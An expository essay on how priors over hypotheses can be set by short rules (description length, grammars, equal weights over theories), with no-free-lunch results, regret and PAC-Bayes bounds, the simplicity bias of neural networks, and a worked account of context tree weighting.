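# Concise rules for weighting hypotheses, and the simplicity bias of neural networks

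## Why large hypothesis spaces need a rule instead of a list of weights

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to cases not yet observed. Statisticians and computer scientists often model it as a competition between hypotheses, which are candidate accounts of how the observations arise. The reasoner gives every hypothesis a starting weight, then moves weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observations well. If there are only three hypotheses, their starting weights can be listed. Most problems of interest have far more, and some have infinitely many, so the weights have to come from a weighting rule, a short procedure that fixes the weight of every hypothesis. One such rule halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it.

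The subject raises two questions. The first, a mathematical one, is how a short rule can replace a list of weights that nobody could write out. The second, an empirical one, is how far artificial neural networks, the systems behind most of modern machine learning, come to behave as if they followed such a rule, and why. Nobody writes a weighting rule into a network, yet trained networks often arrive at simple functions when complicated ones would have fitted the data equally well.

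### Prior, likelihood, posterior and log loss

The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses that a reasoner could end up with. The prior is the set of weights that the hypotheses have before the data come in; these weights sum to at most 1. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and divides by the total over all of them, which gives the posterior, the weights after the data:

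P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) P(h′)

Here h is one hypothesis, D the data, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space.

*A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development*, by Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, describes a child who hears the unfamiliar word "fep" while an adult points at a Dalmatian. The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. To add numbers to this example, suppose that a toy box holds two Dalmatians, two other dogs and four other animals, and that the adult picks a fep at random, names it and puts it back. Suppose also that the child starts with half the weight on "dog" and a quarter each on "Dalmatian" and "animal".

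| "Fep" means | Prior | Likelihood of one given Dalmatian | Posterior after one Dalmatian | Posterior after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 64/81 |
| dog | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/9 | 16/81 |
| animal | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/81 |

All three meanings remain consistent with everything the child has seen. The broader ones lose weight because they spread some of their probability over toys that never appeared, and after three Dalmatians the narrowest meaning has 79% of the weight.

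Log loss measures how well the child predicted each toy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Before the first toy, the child's weighted average gave that particular Dalmatian a probability of 9/32, for a loss of 1.83 bits. The losses for the second and third toys were 1.53 and 1.30 bits. A child who had known the meaning all along would have lost 1 bit each time, from guessing between two Dalmatians. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that anyone can turn a predictor's probabilities into a compression scheme that stores the data in at most two bits more than the predictor's total log loss, so predicting data well amounts to compressing it well.

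### Why a list fails, and why equal weights fail too

Suppose someone describes mushrooms by seven yes/no features, such as whether they have a ring or white gills, and wants to know which are edible. These features distinguish 2^7 = 128 kinds of mushroom. A hypothesis labels every kind as edible or not edible, so there are 2^128 hypotheses, about 3.4 × 10^38.

Seven yes/no features allow 2^128 hypotheses, too many to store a weight for each. Bayes' rule sums over all of them, and a computer that read a billion weights per second would need about 10^22 years to read them once. More memory would not help for long, because an eighth feature squares the number of hypotheses. In general, m yes/no features allow 2^(2^m) labellings, as Poole and Mackworth's artificial-intelligence textbook notes in its section *Limitations*. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so there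 are 2^(2^784) ways to label such pictures. When the features are continuous, the number of hypotheses can be infinite. Perfors and colleagues give the example of all rectangles in a plane, where the modeller specifies a process that generates a corner, a length and a width at random, and that process determines the prior.

Giving every labelling the same weight, 2^-128, makes learning impossible, even though the rule looks fair, takes one line to state and needs no storage.

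Suppose an expert has labelled 64 of the 128 kinds. Every labelling that disagrees with the expert on any of these now has zero weight, which leaves 2^64 labellings, about 1.8 × 10^19, with equal weight. For any kind the expert has not labelled, each remaining labelling has a partner that differs only on that kind, so exactly half of the remaining labellings have "yes" there. The probability that a mushroom of that kind is edible is therefore still 1/2, and each prediction still has a log loss of one bit. This is true even after 127 labels, when two hypotheses remain and they differ only on the last unlabelled kind.

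In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues experimented on networks with seven yes/no inputs and included a baseline learner that picked uniformly at random among the labellings that fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs. It did no better than chance on the other 64. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, describe a reasoner who weights all histories of sky colours equally. After seeing a blue sky for a thousand years, this reasoner must still think green as likely as blue tomorrow. George Boole had already pointed out in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, the balls already drawn carry no information about the next.

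### The no-free-lunch result and inductive bias

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer generalized this failure to learning algorithms in what are now called no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes/no features (temperature, colour, smell) make eight kinds of bowl and 256 possible labellings as tasty or not. Once six kinds have known labels, four labellings remain for the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right under one of the four labellings, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, every algorithm therefore has an error rate of 1/2, including one that predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

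If all functions from inputs to k possible labels are equally probable, the label of an unseen input is independent of the training labels. Any guess is right with probability 1/k, so every algorithm has an expected error of (k − 1)/k on unseen inputs, as Lattimore and Hutter show.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out examples, has no better formal justification than choosing the method that does worst. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which an algorithm's performance depends on the inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Roughly, an algorithm does well to the extent that the functions it favours are the ones that occur. Scientists' trust in cross-validation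 therefore amounts to an implicit prior over functions, which Wolpert says nobody finds easy to write down.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that averaging uniformly over all labellings is itself a drastic assumption, because it amounts to assuming that the world is unlearnable. Wolpert had anticipated this objection. He argued that even without the uniform distribution, there are as many non-uniform distributions that favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse. But that count weights the distributions equally, so it makes the disputed assumption again, this time about distributions instead of labellings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that Wolpert needs to justify the assumption in either case. Their criticism does not refute the weaker claim that for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does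 well.

So a learner that goes beyond its data must favour some hypotheses before it sees the data. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. The definition goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins later distinguished representational bias, which lies in how a learner can state its hypotheses, from procedural bias, which lies in how it searches among them. The term is not a criticism here, since the learner that fails in the mushroom example is the one without bias.

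A prior expresses a bias as numerical weights on hypotheses. In a labelling problem without errors, the likelihood is 1 for a hypothesis that fits all the examples and 0 for any other, so the data can only rule hypotheses out. The remaining hypotheses keep their relative weights, so only the prior favours one over another. Unequal weights are not enough, because they also have to favour the kinds of function that occur in the world. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that under some non-uniform distributions, those with a certain symmetry, all algorithms perform equally well on average, as they do under the uniform distribution.

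There is evidence that labels from real problems tend to have shorter descriptions than random labels. Very few labellings have a short description, because there are few short descriptions. Of the 2^128 mushroom labellings, fewer than one in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than the plain list of 128 answers. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of two standard collections of photographs and of several data tables. For the photographs and most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network itself together took well under the number of bits in the plain list of labels. Uniformly random labels could almost never be compressed this much. The result does not prove that the next problem will be compressible, and no theorem could, but it does make the uniform prior a poor description of the problems people bring to a learning system.

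### Where a neural network's bias can come from

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, arranged in layers of simple units. In the common type that *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses, each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a factor, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces the answer. The factors and constants are the network's parameters. (Practitioners call the factors "weights" and the constants "biases", but these terms are unrelated to the weights of hypotheses and to inductive bias.) If the inputs are the seven features of a mushroom, coded as zeros and ones, and a positive output means "edible", then any setting of the parameters picks out one of the 2^128 labellings.

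Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does this without any reference to simplicity. At each step, the computer takes a few training examples, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss on those examples, and moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with other examples. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the strict form of SGD, which uses one randomly chosen example per step. The common variant averages over a small batch, which takes more computation per step but gives a steadier direction.

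One of the networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on seven-input functions has ten layers of 40 units and well over 10,000 parameters, although there are only 128 possible inputs. It can compute all 2^128 labellings of those inputs, so after fitting 64 examples it could still give any labels to the other 64. The counting argument therefore implies that it should fail to predict the other labels.

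But SGD moves through parameter settings, and many settings can compute the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 40 different units can be rearranged in 40 factorial ways, about 8 × 10^47, which is more than the number of labellings. Doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving what comes out also changes nothing. If the next layer multiplies a unit's output by zero, the parameters feeding that unit can take any value. Some functions allow more of this last kind of freedom than others, because a function that a small network can compute leaves many units of a large network idle. Madhow and Wang show how to rewrite one small network as exponentially many large ones that compute practically the same function. Drawing parameters uniformly at random can therefore give functions very uneven probabilities,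 and experiments on seven-input networks have measured this unevenness.

A network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and layers, together with the distribution of its random starting parameters. This bias is present before any training. Inductive bias can also come from the training procedure, since SGD might reach some of the well-fitting parameter settings much more easily than others. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also lists the choice of loss, and any penalty the designers add to it, as parts of the training procedure.

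Researchers can separate the effect of the architecture from that of training with SGD by removing SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) discusses a procedure called guess and check, which draws parameters at random until a draw fits all the training examples. The procedure doesn't favor any of the settings that fit over the others. If the resulting network still predicts unseen examples well, that is due to the architecture, and any further improvement under SGD is due to training.

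The data are the remaining source of a network's preference among hypotheses, and the hardest to separate from the others. Usually the data only rule functions out, and a bias towards simple functions helps only if the true function is simple. But a network trained on thousands of different small problems may learn from them a preference that neither its architecture nor SGD supplied, and apply it to a new problem.

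## Rules that fix the weight of every hypothesis

The weights in a prior must sum to at most 1, and the rule "halve the weight for each extra bit of description" can break this limit. If every string of bits counts as a description, the two one-bit strings get 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings get 1/4 each, and so on. The strings of each length add 1 to the total, so the sum is infinite. The rule must therefore restrict which strings count as descriptions.

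### Weights from description length

The usual restriction is to a prefix code. A code gives each thing it can describe a string of bits, called its codeword, and it is a prefix code if no codeword is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a prefix code for four letters: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The string 0111010110 can be read from left to right as ADABC, because each letter can be identified as soon as its last bit arrives. If the codewords were 10, 110, 1 and 0 instead, the string 110 could mean B, CA or CCD.

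Kraft's inequality is the fact that the codeword lengths L₁, L₂, … of any prefix code satisfy

Σ 2^(−Lᵢ) ≤ 1

The proof matches each codeword with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that codeword. For a codeword of L bits, these numbers fill an interval of length 2^−L. For instance, the codeword 0 covers the lower half of the line from 0 to 1, and 10 covers the next quarter. Two intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix code. The intervals therefore fit on a line of length 1 without overlapping, so their lengths sum to at most 1.

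Conversely, given any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can lay out intervals of the corresponding sizes from left to right, largest first, and read a codeword off the left end of each.

A reasoner who describes hypotheses in a prefix code can give each one the weight 2^−L, where L is the length of its description in bits, and the weights will never sum to more than 1. This weight is also the chance that L tosses of a fair coin produce the hypothesis's codeword.

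The code can cover infinitely many hypotheses. One of Bédard's codes writes a string of n bits as n zeros, then a 1, then the string itself, which takes 2n + 1 bits. A second code uses this method only for the string's length, and then gives the string. For a string of 100 bits, the first code needs 201 bits and the second needs 113, so the second gives the string 2^88 times as much weight. Both codes satisfy Kraft's inequality, so the inequality is no reason to prefer either.

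Weights can also be turned into codes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains in its background material that rounding −log₂ P up to a whole number gives valid codeword lengths for any probability distribution P. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others match these chances exactly. Reporting the winner then takes 2 bits on average, while numbering the horses would take 3.

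Every prior is therefore the description-length rule for some code, up to rounding. Sterkenburg (2026) concludes from this in *Solomonoff Induction* that "simple" is relative to a code in exactly the way that "probable" is relative to a distribution.

Because the weights sum to at most 1, at most k hypotheses can have a weight of 1/k or more, so in an infinite hypothesis space all but a few weights must be tiny. Only finitely many descriptions are shorter than any given length, so the weights have to shrink towards zero as descriptions get longer. This holds only in the long run, and a rule can still give half of all the weight to one hypothesis with a description of a million bits.

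### Weights from a grammar

A grammar lists the ways to build formulas from smaller ones. If each way has a probability, the grammar generates formulas at random, and a formula's weight is the probability of generating it.

A simple grammar can generate formulas about objects with three yes/no features, x1, x2 and x3. A formula F is a single feature with probability 1/2 (split equally among the three), "not F" with probability 1/4, and "F and F" with probability 1/4. Each F inside "not F" or "F and F" is a new formula generated by the same rules. Each F produces three-quarters of a new F on average, so the process stops with probability 1 and the weights of all the formulas sum to 1. If the grammar chose "and" three times out of four, the process would sometimes go on forever, and the weights of the finished formulas would sum to less than 1.

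| Formula | Probabilities multiplied | Weight | −log₂ of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2.6 bits |
| not not x1 | 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/6 | 1/96 | 6.6 bits |
| x1 and x1 | 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6 | 1/144 | 7.2 bits |
| x1 and not x2 | 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6 | 1/576 | 9.2 bits |
| not x2 and x1 | 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/6 | 1/576 | 9.2 bits |

Before any data, the odds are 96 to 1 in favour of "x1" over "x1 and not x2". This preference for short formulas needs no separate rule, because every extra symbol requires another choice, and every choice multiplies the weight by a number below 1.

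Examples can reverse these odds. Three features distinguish eight kinds of object, of which four satisfy "x1" and two satisfy "x1 and not x2". Suppose a teacher draws examples at random from the concept, with every kind in it equally likely. An object that satisfies both formulas has probability 1/4 under "x1" and 1/2 under "x1 and not x2", so each such example doubles the odds for the narrower formula. After six examples "x1" still leads by 96 to 64, but after a seventh "x1 and not x2" leads by 128 to 96.

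The size principle is the tendency of random examples to favour the smallest concept that contains them. It also explains why three Dalmatians favoured the narrowest meaning of "fep". The principle depends on how the examples are chosen. If the teacher picks objects without regard to the concept and then labels them, both formulas give the same labels to all seven objects, and the odds stay at 96 to 1. Only an object with both x1 and x2 would distinguish the formulas. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people follow the principle more often, though not consistently, when it is explicit that the examples are random draws from the concept.

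The table also shows that different formulas can describe the same concept. "x1", "not not x1" and "x1 and x1" are true of the same objects. No observation can distinguish equivalent formulas, so a reasoner who cares about the concept should add their weights, which gives 53/288 for these three. "x1 and not x2" and "not x2 and x1" together have 1/288. If we count only these five formulas, the odds in favor of the broader concept fall from 96:1 to 53:1, and the narrower concept has the greater weight after six examples instead of seven. Longer equivalent formulas change the totals a little more. Similarly, the probability that a network with random parameters computes a given function is the total probability of all the parameter settings that compute it.

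In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues used a richer grammar to model how people learn categories. Each formula consists of one or more alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". An example with two alternatives is "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0". The weight of a formula falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in it, but some symbols lower the weight more than others. If the grammar adds conditions more often than alternatives, an extra "or" lowers the weight more than an extra "and".

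Goodman and colleagues saw no good reason to choose particular probabilities for these steps, so they averaged over all possible values. With four features, this gives a weight of 1/288 to "feature 1 is 0" (the paper prints half of that, apparently by a slip) and about 5.9 × 10^−8 to the two-sense example, so the odds are about 59,000 to 1. Because of the averaging, once a formula has mentioned a feature, mentioning it again lowers the formula's weight less, since the first mention is some evidence that the grammar produces that feature often. Replacing feature 2 with a second use of feature 1 in the two-sense example raises its weight to 1.6 × 10^−7.

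### Equal weights for theories, shared among their special cases

Rules based on description lengths or grammars give more weight to hypotheses that are short to write down. A rule can also favor simple hypotheses without measuring length, by grouping hypotheses into high-level theories, giving every theory the same weight, and dividing each theory's weight equally among its special cases. If there are only two theories, A with 10 special cases and B with 1,000, then each special case of A gets 1/20 and each special case of B gets 1/2,000. Under this rule, a theory is complicated if it allows many possibilities, however long its statement is.

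Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets five heads, in a particular order. One theory is that the coin is fair, which gives this sequence a probability of 1/1024. The other is that the coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Under this theory, the sequence's probability is the average of p⁵(1 − p)⁵ over all values of p, which is 5! × 5!/11!, or 1/2772. If the two theories started with equal weight, the fair-coin theory now has 73% of the total weight.

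The fair coin is favored even though the unknown bias includes it as a special case and so always has a value that fits at least as well. The unknown bias does worse because it puts some of its weight on values like 0.1 and 0.9, which make five heads in ten tosses very unlikely. This disadvantage grows with more tosses if half are still heads, and after 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds for the fair coin are about 8 to 1. Other data favor the unknown bias. Averaging over its possible values gives any particular sequence with nine heads in ten tosses a probability of 1/110, more than nine times what the fair coin gives it.

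*Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes*, an online essay, argues that this is a better way to favor simple hypotheses than counting symbols. Its author would rather derive that preference from a more basic principle, equal treatment of rival theories, than assume it. People who prefer simple theories also seem to care about what a theory claims, such as how many kinds of entity it involves and how uniform its laws are. The number of characters needed to state it is at best a rough guide to that.

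The essay acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as a high-level theory. Ptolemy's astronomy has the planets circling the Earth, and Copernicus's has them circling the Sun. These could be two theories, or two versions of the single theory that planets move in circles. The choice affects the weights. If someone treats theories A and B above as one theory and divides the weight evenly among all 1,010 special cases, each gets 1/1,010 and the preference for simplicity disappears. If there are infinitely many high-level theories, they cannot all have equal weight, so some other rule would have to set their weights.

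A commenter on the essay objected that weighting by program length (the most general form of the description-length rule) is itself a case of equal treatment. The same is true of any prefix code. A fraction 2^−L of all bit strings of some great length begin with a given codeword of L bits, so weighting those strings equally gives the codeword a weight of 2^−L. The author replied that equal treatment of bit strings depends on an arbitrary choice of language, and hopes, but has not yet shown, that applying it to a theory's fundamental entities would be less arbitrary. Everyone agrees on the grouping for the coin, but for rival theories of the planets the grouping is a large part of what has to be settled.

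How a theory's weight is divided among its special cases also matters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a textbook by Christopher Bishop that compares polynomials of different orders by the probability each order gives to the data, averaged over possible coefficients. Polynomials of intermediate order score highest. Wilson attributes this to the use of the same prior for every coefficient, rather than to a penalty on very flexible theories. If the prior makes smaller coefficients more likely for higher powers, a polynomial of arbitrarily high order can score highest, because most of its weight is then on curves nearly as smooth as those of low order.

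### How much a mixture can lose

A mixture keeps all the hypotheses and predicts with their weighted average, as the child did with the three meanings of "fep". Its total log loss has a simple limit. Write w(i) for the starting weight of hypothesis i and Pᵢ(x) for the probability that this hypothesis gives to the whole sequence of observations x. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

M(x) = Σ w(j) Pⱼ(x) ≥ w(i) Pᵢ(x)

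where the sum runs over every hypothesis j. It is at least as large as any one of its terms, since none of them is negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log M(x) ≤ −log Pᵢ(x) − log w(i)

The probabilities of successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so the total log loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. The mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i, which is its total log loss minus that of i, is therefore at most −log w(i). Sterkenburg shows that this holds for any countable set of hypotheses with positive weights that sum to at most 1.

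In the "fep" example, the child's regret relative to "Dalmatian" is 1.66 bits after three toys, within the 2-bit limit set by that hypothesis's starting weight of 1/4.

The bound holds for every sequence, even if all the hypotheses are false, and it does not grow with the number of predictions. A mixture that uses a description-length prior loses at most 100 bits more than any hypothesis with a 100-bit description. Over 10,000 predictions, that averages at most a hundredth of a bit per prediction.

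Equal weights for the 2^128 mushroom labellings also satisfy the bound, but the limit on the regret relative to the correct labelling is then 128 bits. Guessing all 128 labels by coin flips loses no more than that, so the guarantee is worthless here. It is useful only for hypotheses with substantial weight.

### How far the true error can exceed the training error

Many learning systems choose a single hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them. A hypothesis's training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. A learner that searches a large hypothesis space will usually find a hypothesis with a low training error, perhaps only by luck. The weights limit how far below its true error a hypothesis's training error is likely to fall by luck.

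Suppose the m training examples are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. For a single hypothesis chosen before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error exceeds the training error by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). But the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the bound has to cover every hypothesis at once. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) does this by giving each hypothesis its own margin ε.

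Let d be the total chance of failure that the learner will accept, and let hypothesis h use up the share w(h) × d of it. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to w(h) × d and solving for ε gives the margin for h:

ε(h) = √[(ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m]

The chance that some hypothesis exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the separate chances. That sum is at most d, because the weights sum to at most 1. For a hypothesis with a description of L bits, w(h) = 2^−L and ln(1/w(h)) = L ln 2. So, with probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis in the space satisfies

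true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m]

With 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06 for a 100-bit hypothesis and 0.19 for a 1,000-bit one. For 10,000 bits it is 0.59, which makes the bound useless, since guessing at random between two labels has an error of only 0.5. Four times as many examples would halve each figure. If the 100-bit hypothesis makes no errors in training, a sharper version of the bound in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) limits its true error to about 0.014.

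To apply the bound to a neural network, Wilson explains, one trains the network by any method, compresses it into a file, and sets L to the file's length plus a few bits that make the code a prefix code. Keeping the added term near 0.06 takes roughly 100 examples per bit, so even a one-megabyte file would require almost 800 million examples. The network must therefore compress well for the bound to be informative. According to Wilson, researchers have nevertheless obtained informative bounds for networks with millions and even billions of parameters.

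### Why any weights will do if someone fixes them in advance

Both proofs use only the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose we swap the 20-bit codeword of a simple rule with the 500-bit codeword of a labelling that has no discernible pattern. Both guarantees still hold, but they are now better for the patternless labelling than for the rule. Mingard and colleagues similarly point out that, under standard bounds in learning theory, a learner that fits its data with a hypothesis from a small set of very complex ones gets as good a bound as a learner whose small set contains only simple ones. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) notes that the "prior" in such bounds need not have anything to do with prior beliefs. Wilson adds that it need not include the true hypothesis, and that the training method need not use it. If the prior suits the problem badly, the bound is loose but still valid.

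The learner must choose the weights before seeing the data. Suppose a learner memorizes 10,000 training labels that were set by coin flips, then gives all the weight to the resulting hypothesis. The training error and ln(1/w) are both 0, so the formula would limit the true error to about 0.012. If new cases do not repeat the training examples, the true error is actually 0.5.

So the mathematics does not favour hypotheses that look simple to people. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that guarantees of this kind nevertheless justify a preference for simplicity. He calls a class of hypotheses simple if it can fit only a limited variety of labellings. The training error is a reliable guide to the true error only for simple classes. A learner who wants that reliability must therefore sometimes choose a simpler class even when a richer one fits the data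 slightly better. The argument does not depend on the truth being simple.

This is compatible with the freedom to choose any weights, because the simplicity is a property of the class rather than of the individual hypotheses in it. A class containing only one very intricate labelling is as simple as a class can be. Sterkenburg's argument is a reason to concentrate weight on few hypotheses, but it doesn't determine which ones. If a learner chooses badly, the mistake will at least be visible in the error bound, because the favoured hypotheses will have high training errors, the ones that fit well will have large added terms, and no hypothesis will have a good guarantee.

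## Predicting with the weights without listing the hypotheses

A mixture predicts by summing over every hypothesis, and a short rule for the weights does not shorten that sum, which still has 2^128 terms in the mushroom example. In some hypothesis spaces, however, the same few numbers appear in so many terms that a computer can calculate each number once and reuse it. For example, (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd, so the left side gives the sum of four products with one multiplication. With twenty brackets of two terms each, nineteen multiplications give the sum of more than a million products.

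### Averaging over every pattern of memory

Suppose the probability of the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s depends on the symbols just before it, called its context. The number of earlier symbols needed to predict the next one can vary. In English, for example, the letter after a q is almost always u, whatever came before the q, but knowing what came before an h helps in guessing the letter after it.

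A model here is a choice of which contexts to distinguish. For example, one model has three contexts: the last symbol was 1, the last two were 00, or the last two were 10. Each context has its own unknown probability that the next symbol is 1. The model is a tree that branches on the last symbol and, if that was 0, on the symbol before it. Its depth, the largest number of earlier symbols it uses, is two.

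A model of depth at most D either ignores the past altogether or branches on the last symbol, with a model of depth at most D − 1 on each branch. The number of models is therefore

N(D) = N(D − 1)² + 1

with N(0) = 1. For D from 0 to 5 this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 models. For D = 10 it gives about 1.4 × 10^181.

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presents context tree weighting, a method designed for compressing data. It averages over all of these models, and over all values of their unknown probabilities, while updating only D + 1 stored records for each new symbol, or 11 records when D = 10.

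The prior comes from building the tree with tosses of a fair coin. The tree starts with no memory, and the first toss decides whether it stops there or branches on the last symbol. Each new branch gets its own toss, except at depth D, where the tree has to stop. A model that takes L tosses has weight 2^−L. The record of the tosses is also a prefix code for the model, so this is a description-length rule. The model without memory takes one toss, so its weight is 1/2. The three-context model takes five tosses if D is at least 3, so its weight is 1/32.

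### The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate

Each context also needs a rule for its unknown probability. Context tree weighting uses the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate, named after two information theorists who published on it in 1981. If a context has so far preceded a zeros and b ones, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

The estimated probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 1/2 at the start, 3/4 after a single 1 and 5/6 after two. Multiplying the successive estimates gives a probability for the whole sequence of symbols that followed the context. This product equals the average of the probabilities that coins of every possible bias would give the sequence, with more weight on biases near 0 and 1 than on those in the middle.

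Weighting every bias equally, as in the earlier coin example, gives the estimate (b + 1)/(a + b + 2) instead. This estimate stays closer to ½ and can have a higher log loss. On a run of 1,000 ones, its total log loss is 10.0 bits, compared with 5.8 bits for the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate. Willems and colleagues prove that over n symbols, the log loss of the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate exceeds that of the best fixed probability chosen in hindsight by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits. No bound of ½ log₂ n plus a constant holds for the equal-weight estimate.

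With D = 1 there are two models, each with weight 1/2. Suppose the symbol before the data was 0 and the data are 1, 0, 1, 0. The model with one symbol of memory keeps separate counts for symbols that follow a 0 and symbols that follow a 1.

| | First symbol: 1 | Second: 0 | Third: 1 | Fourth: 0 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/128 |
| One symbol of memory | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 9/64 |

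The mixture gives the data a probability of 1/2 × 3/128 + 1/2 × 9/64 = 21/256. The memory model contributes 18/256 to this total, so its posterior weight is 18/21 = 6/7. The probability that the fifth symbol is 1 is 1/2 under the model without memory and 5/6 under the memory model. The mixture's prediction is therefore 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14, or about 79%.

### Why the recursion gives the exact average

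With larger D, the method stores two numbers for each context s. E(s) is the Krichevsky–Trofimov probability of all the symbols that have followed s. W(s) combines this with the corresponding numbers for longer contexts:

W(s) = E(s) if s has length D

W(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ W(0s) W(1s) if s is shorter

Here 0s and 1s are the context s with one earlier symbol added at the front. The computer starts from the longest contexts and works towards the empty context, the root of the tree. Willems and colleagues prove that W(root) is exactly the probability that the full Bayesian mixture gives to the data.

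The proof is by induction from the longest contexts. A context of length D has only one possible model, so W is correct there. For a shorter context s, the induction hypothesis is that W(0s) and W(1s) are the correct weighted sums over all the ways of continuing the tree on their branches. Multiplying the two sums pairs every way of continuing one branch with every way of continuing the other, and each pair is one model that branches at s. The model's weight is the product of the pair's two weights and the ½ for the toss that led to branching. The probability the model gives to the data that follow s is the product of the probabilities from the two branches, because each symbol belongs to exactly one branch. Adding ½ E(s) accounts for the remaining possibility, stopping at s.

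Writing out the case D = 2 shows the pairing:

W(root) = ½ E(root) + ½ [½ E(0) + ½ E(00) E(10)] × [½ E(1) + ½ E(01) E(11)]

Multiplying this out gives five terms, one for each model. The model without memory has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/8, which match the probabilities from the coin tosses. At D = 10, the last multiplication combines two sums of about 3.8 × 10^90 terms each, but the computer never writes out either sum.

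Willems and colleagues work through an example with D = 3, in which the string 0110100 follows the symbols 010. The recursion gives the string a probability of 95/32,768, which is the weighted average over 26 models. The model without memory contributes 40 of the 95 parts, so the seven symbols have lowered its weight from 50% to 42%.

Each new symbol changes only the D + 1 contexts that match the most recent symbols, one of each length from 0 to D. To find the probability that the next symbol is a 1, the computer works out what W(root) would become if it were, and divides that by the current W(root).

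The mixture's regret relative to any one model, for any values of the model's probabilities, has two parts. One is the number of tosses in the model's description, which is the −log w(i) bound for mixtures. The other comes from having to learn the unknown probabilities. With c contexts and n symbols (n at least c), the second part is at most c × (½ log₂(n/c) + 1) bits. For the three-context model and 1,000 symbols, the total is at most 5 + 15.6 = 20.6 bits, or about a fiftieth of a bit per symbol, even if the mixture includes 10^181 other models. *Context-Tree Weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, 2023) proves a similar bound for larger alphabets. It also uses an older theorem of Jorma Rissanen to show that no other predictor can do substantially better on average, even for a small fraction of the possible parameter values.

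The method is fast even without a preference for simple models. Willems and colleagues show that varying the stopping probability with depth can give every model the same weight. For D = 4, this requires a probability of 1/677 of stopping at the root. The recursion is as fast as before, but the first part of the regret bound becomes the same for every model. At D = 10 it is 602 bits, compared with 5 bits for the three-context model under the coin-toss prior.

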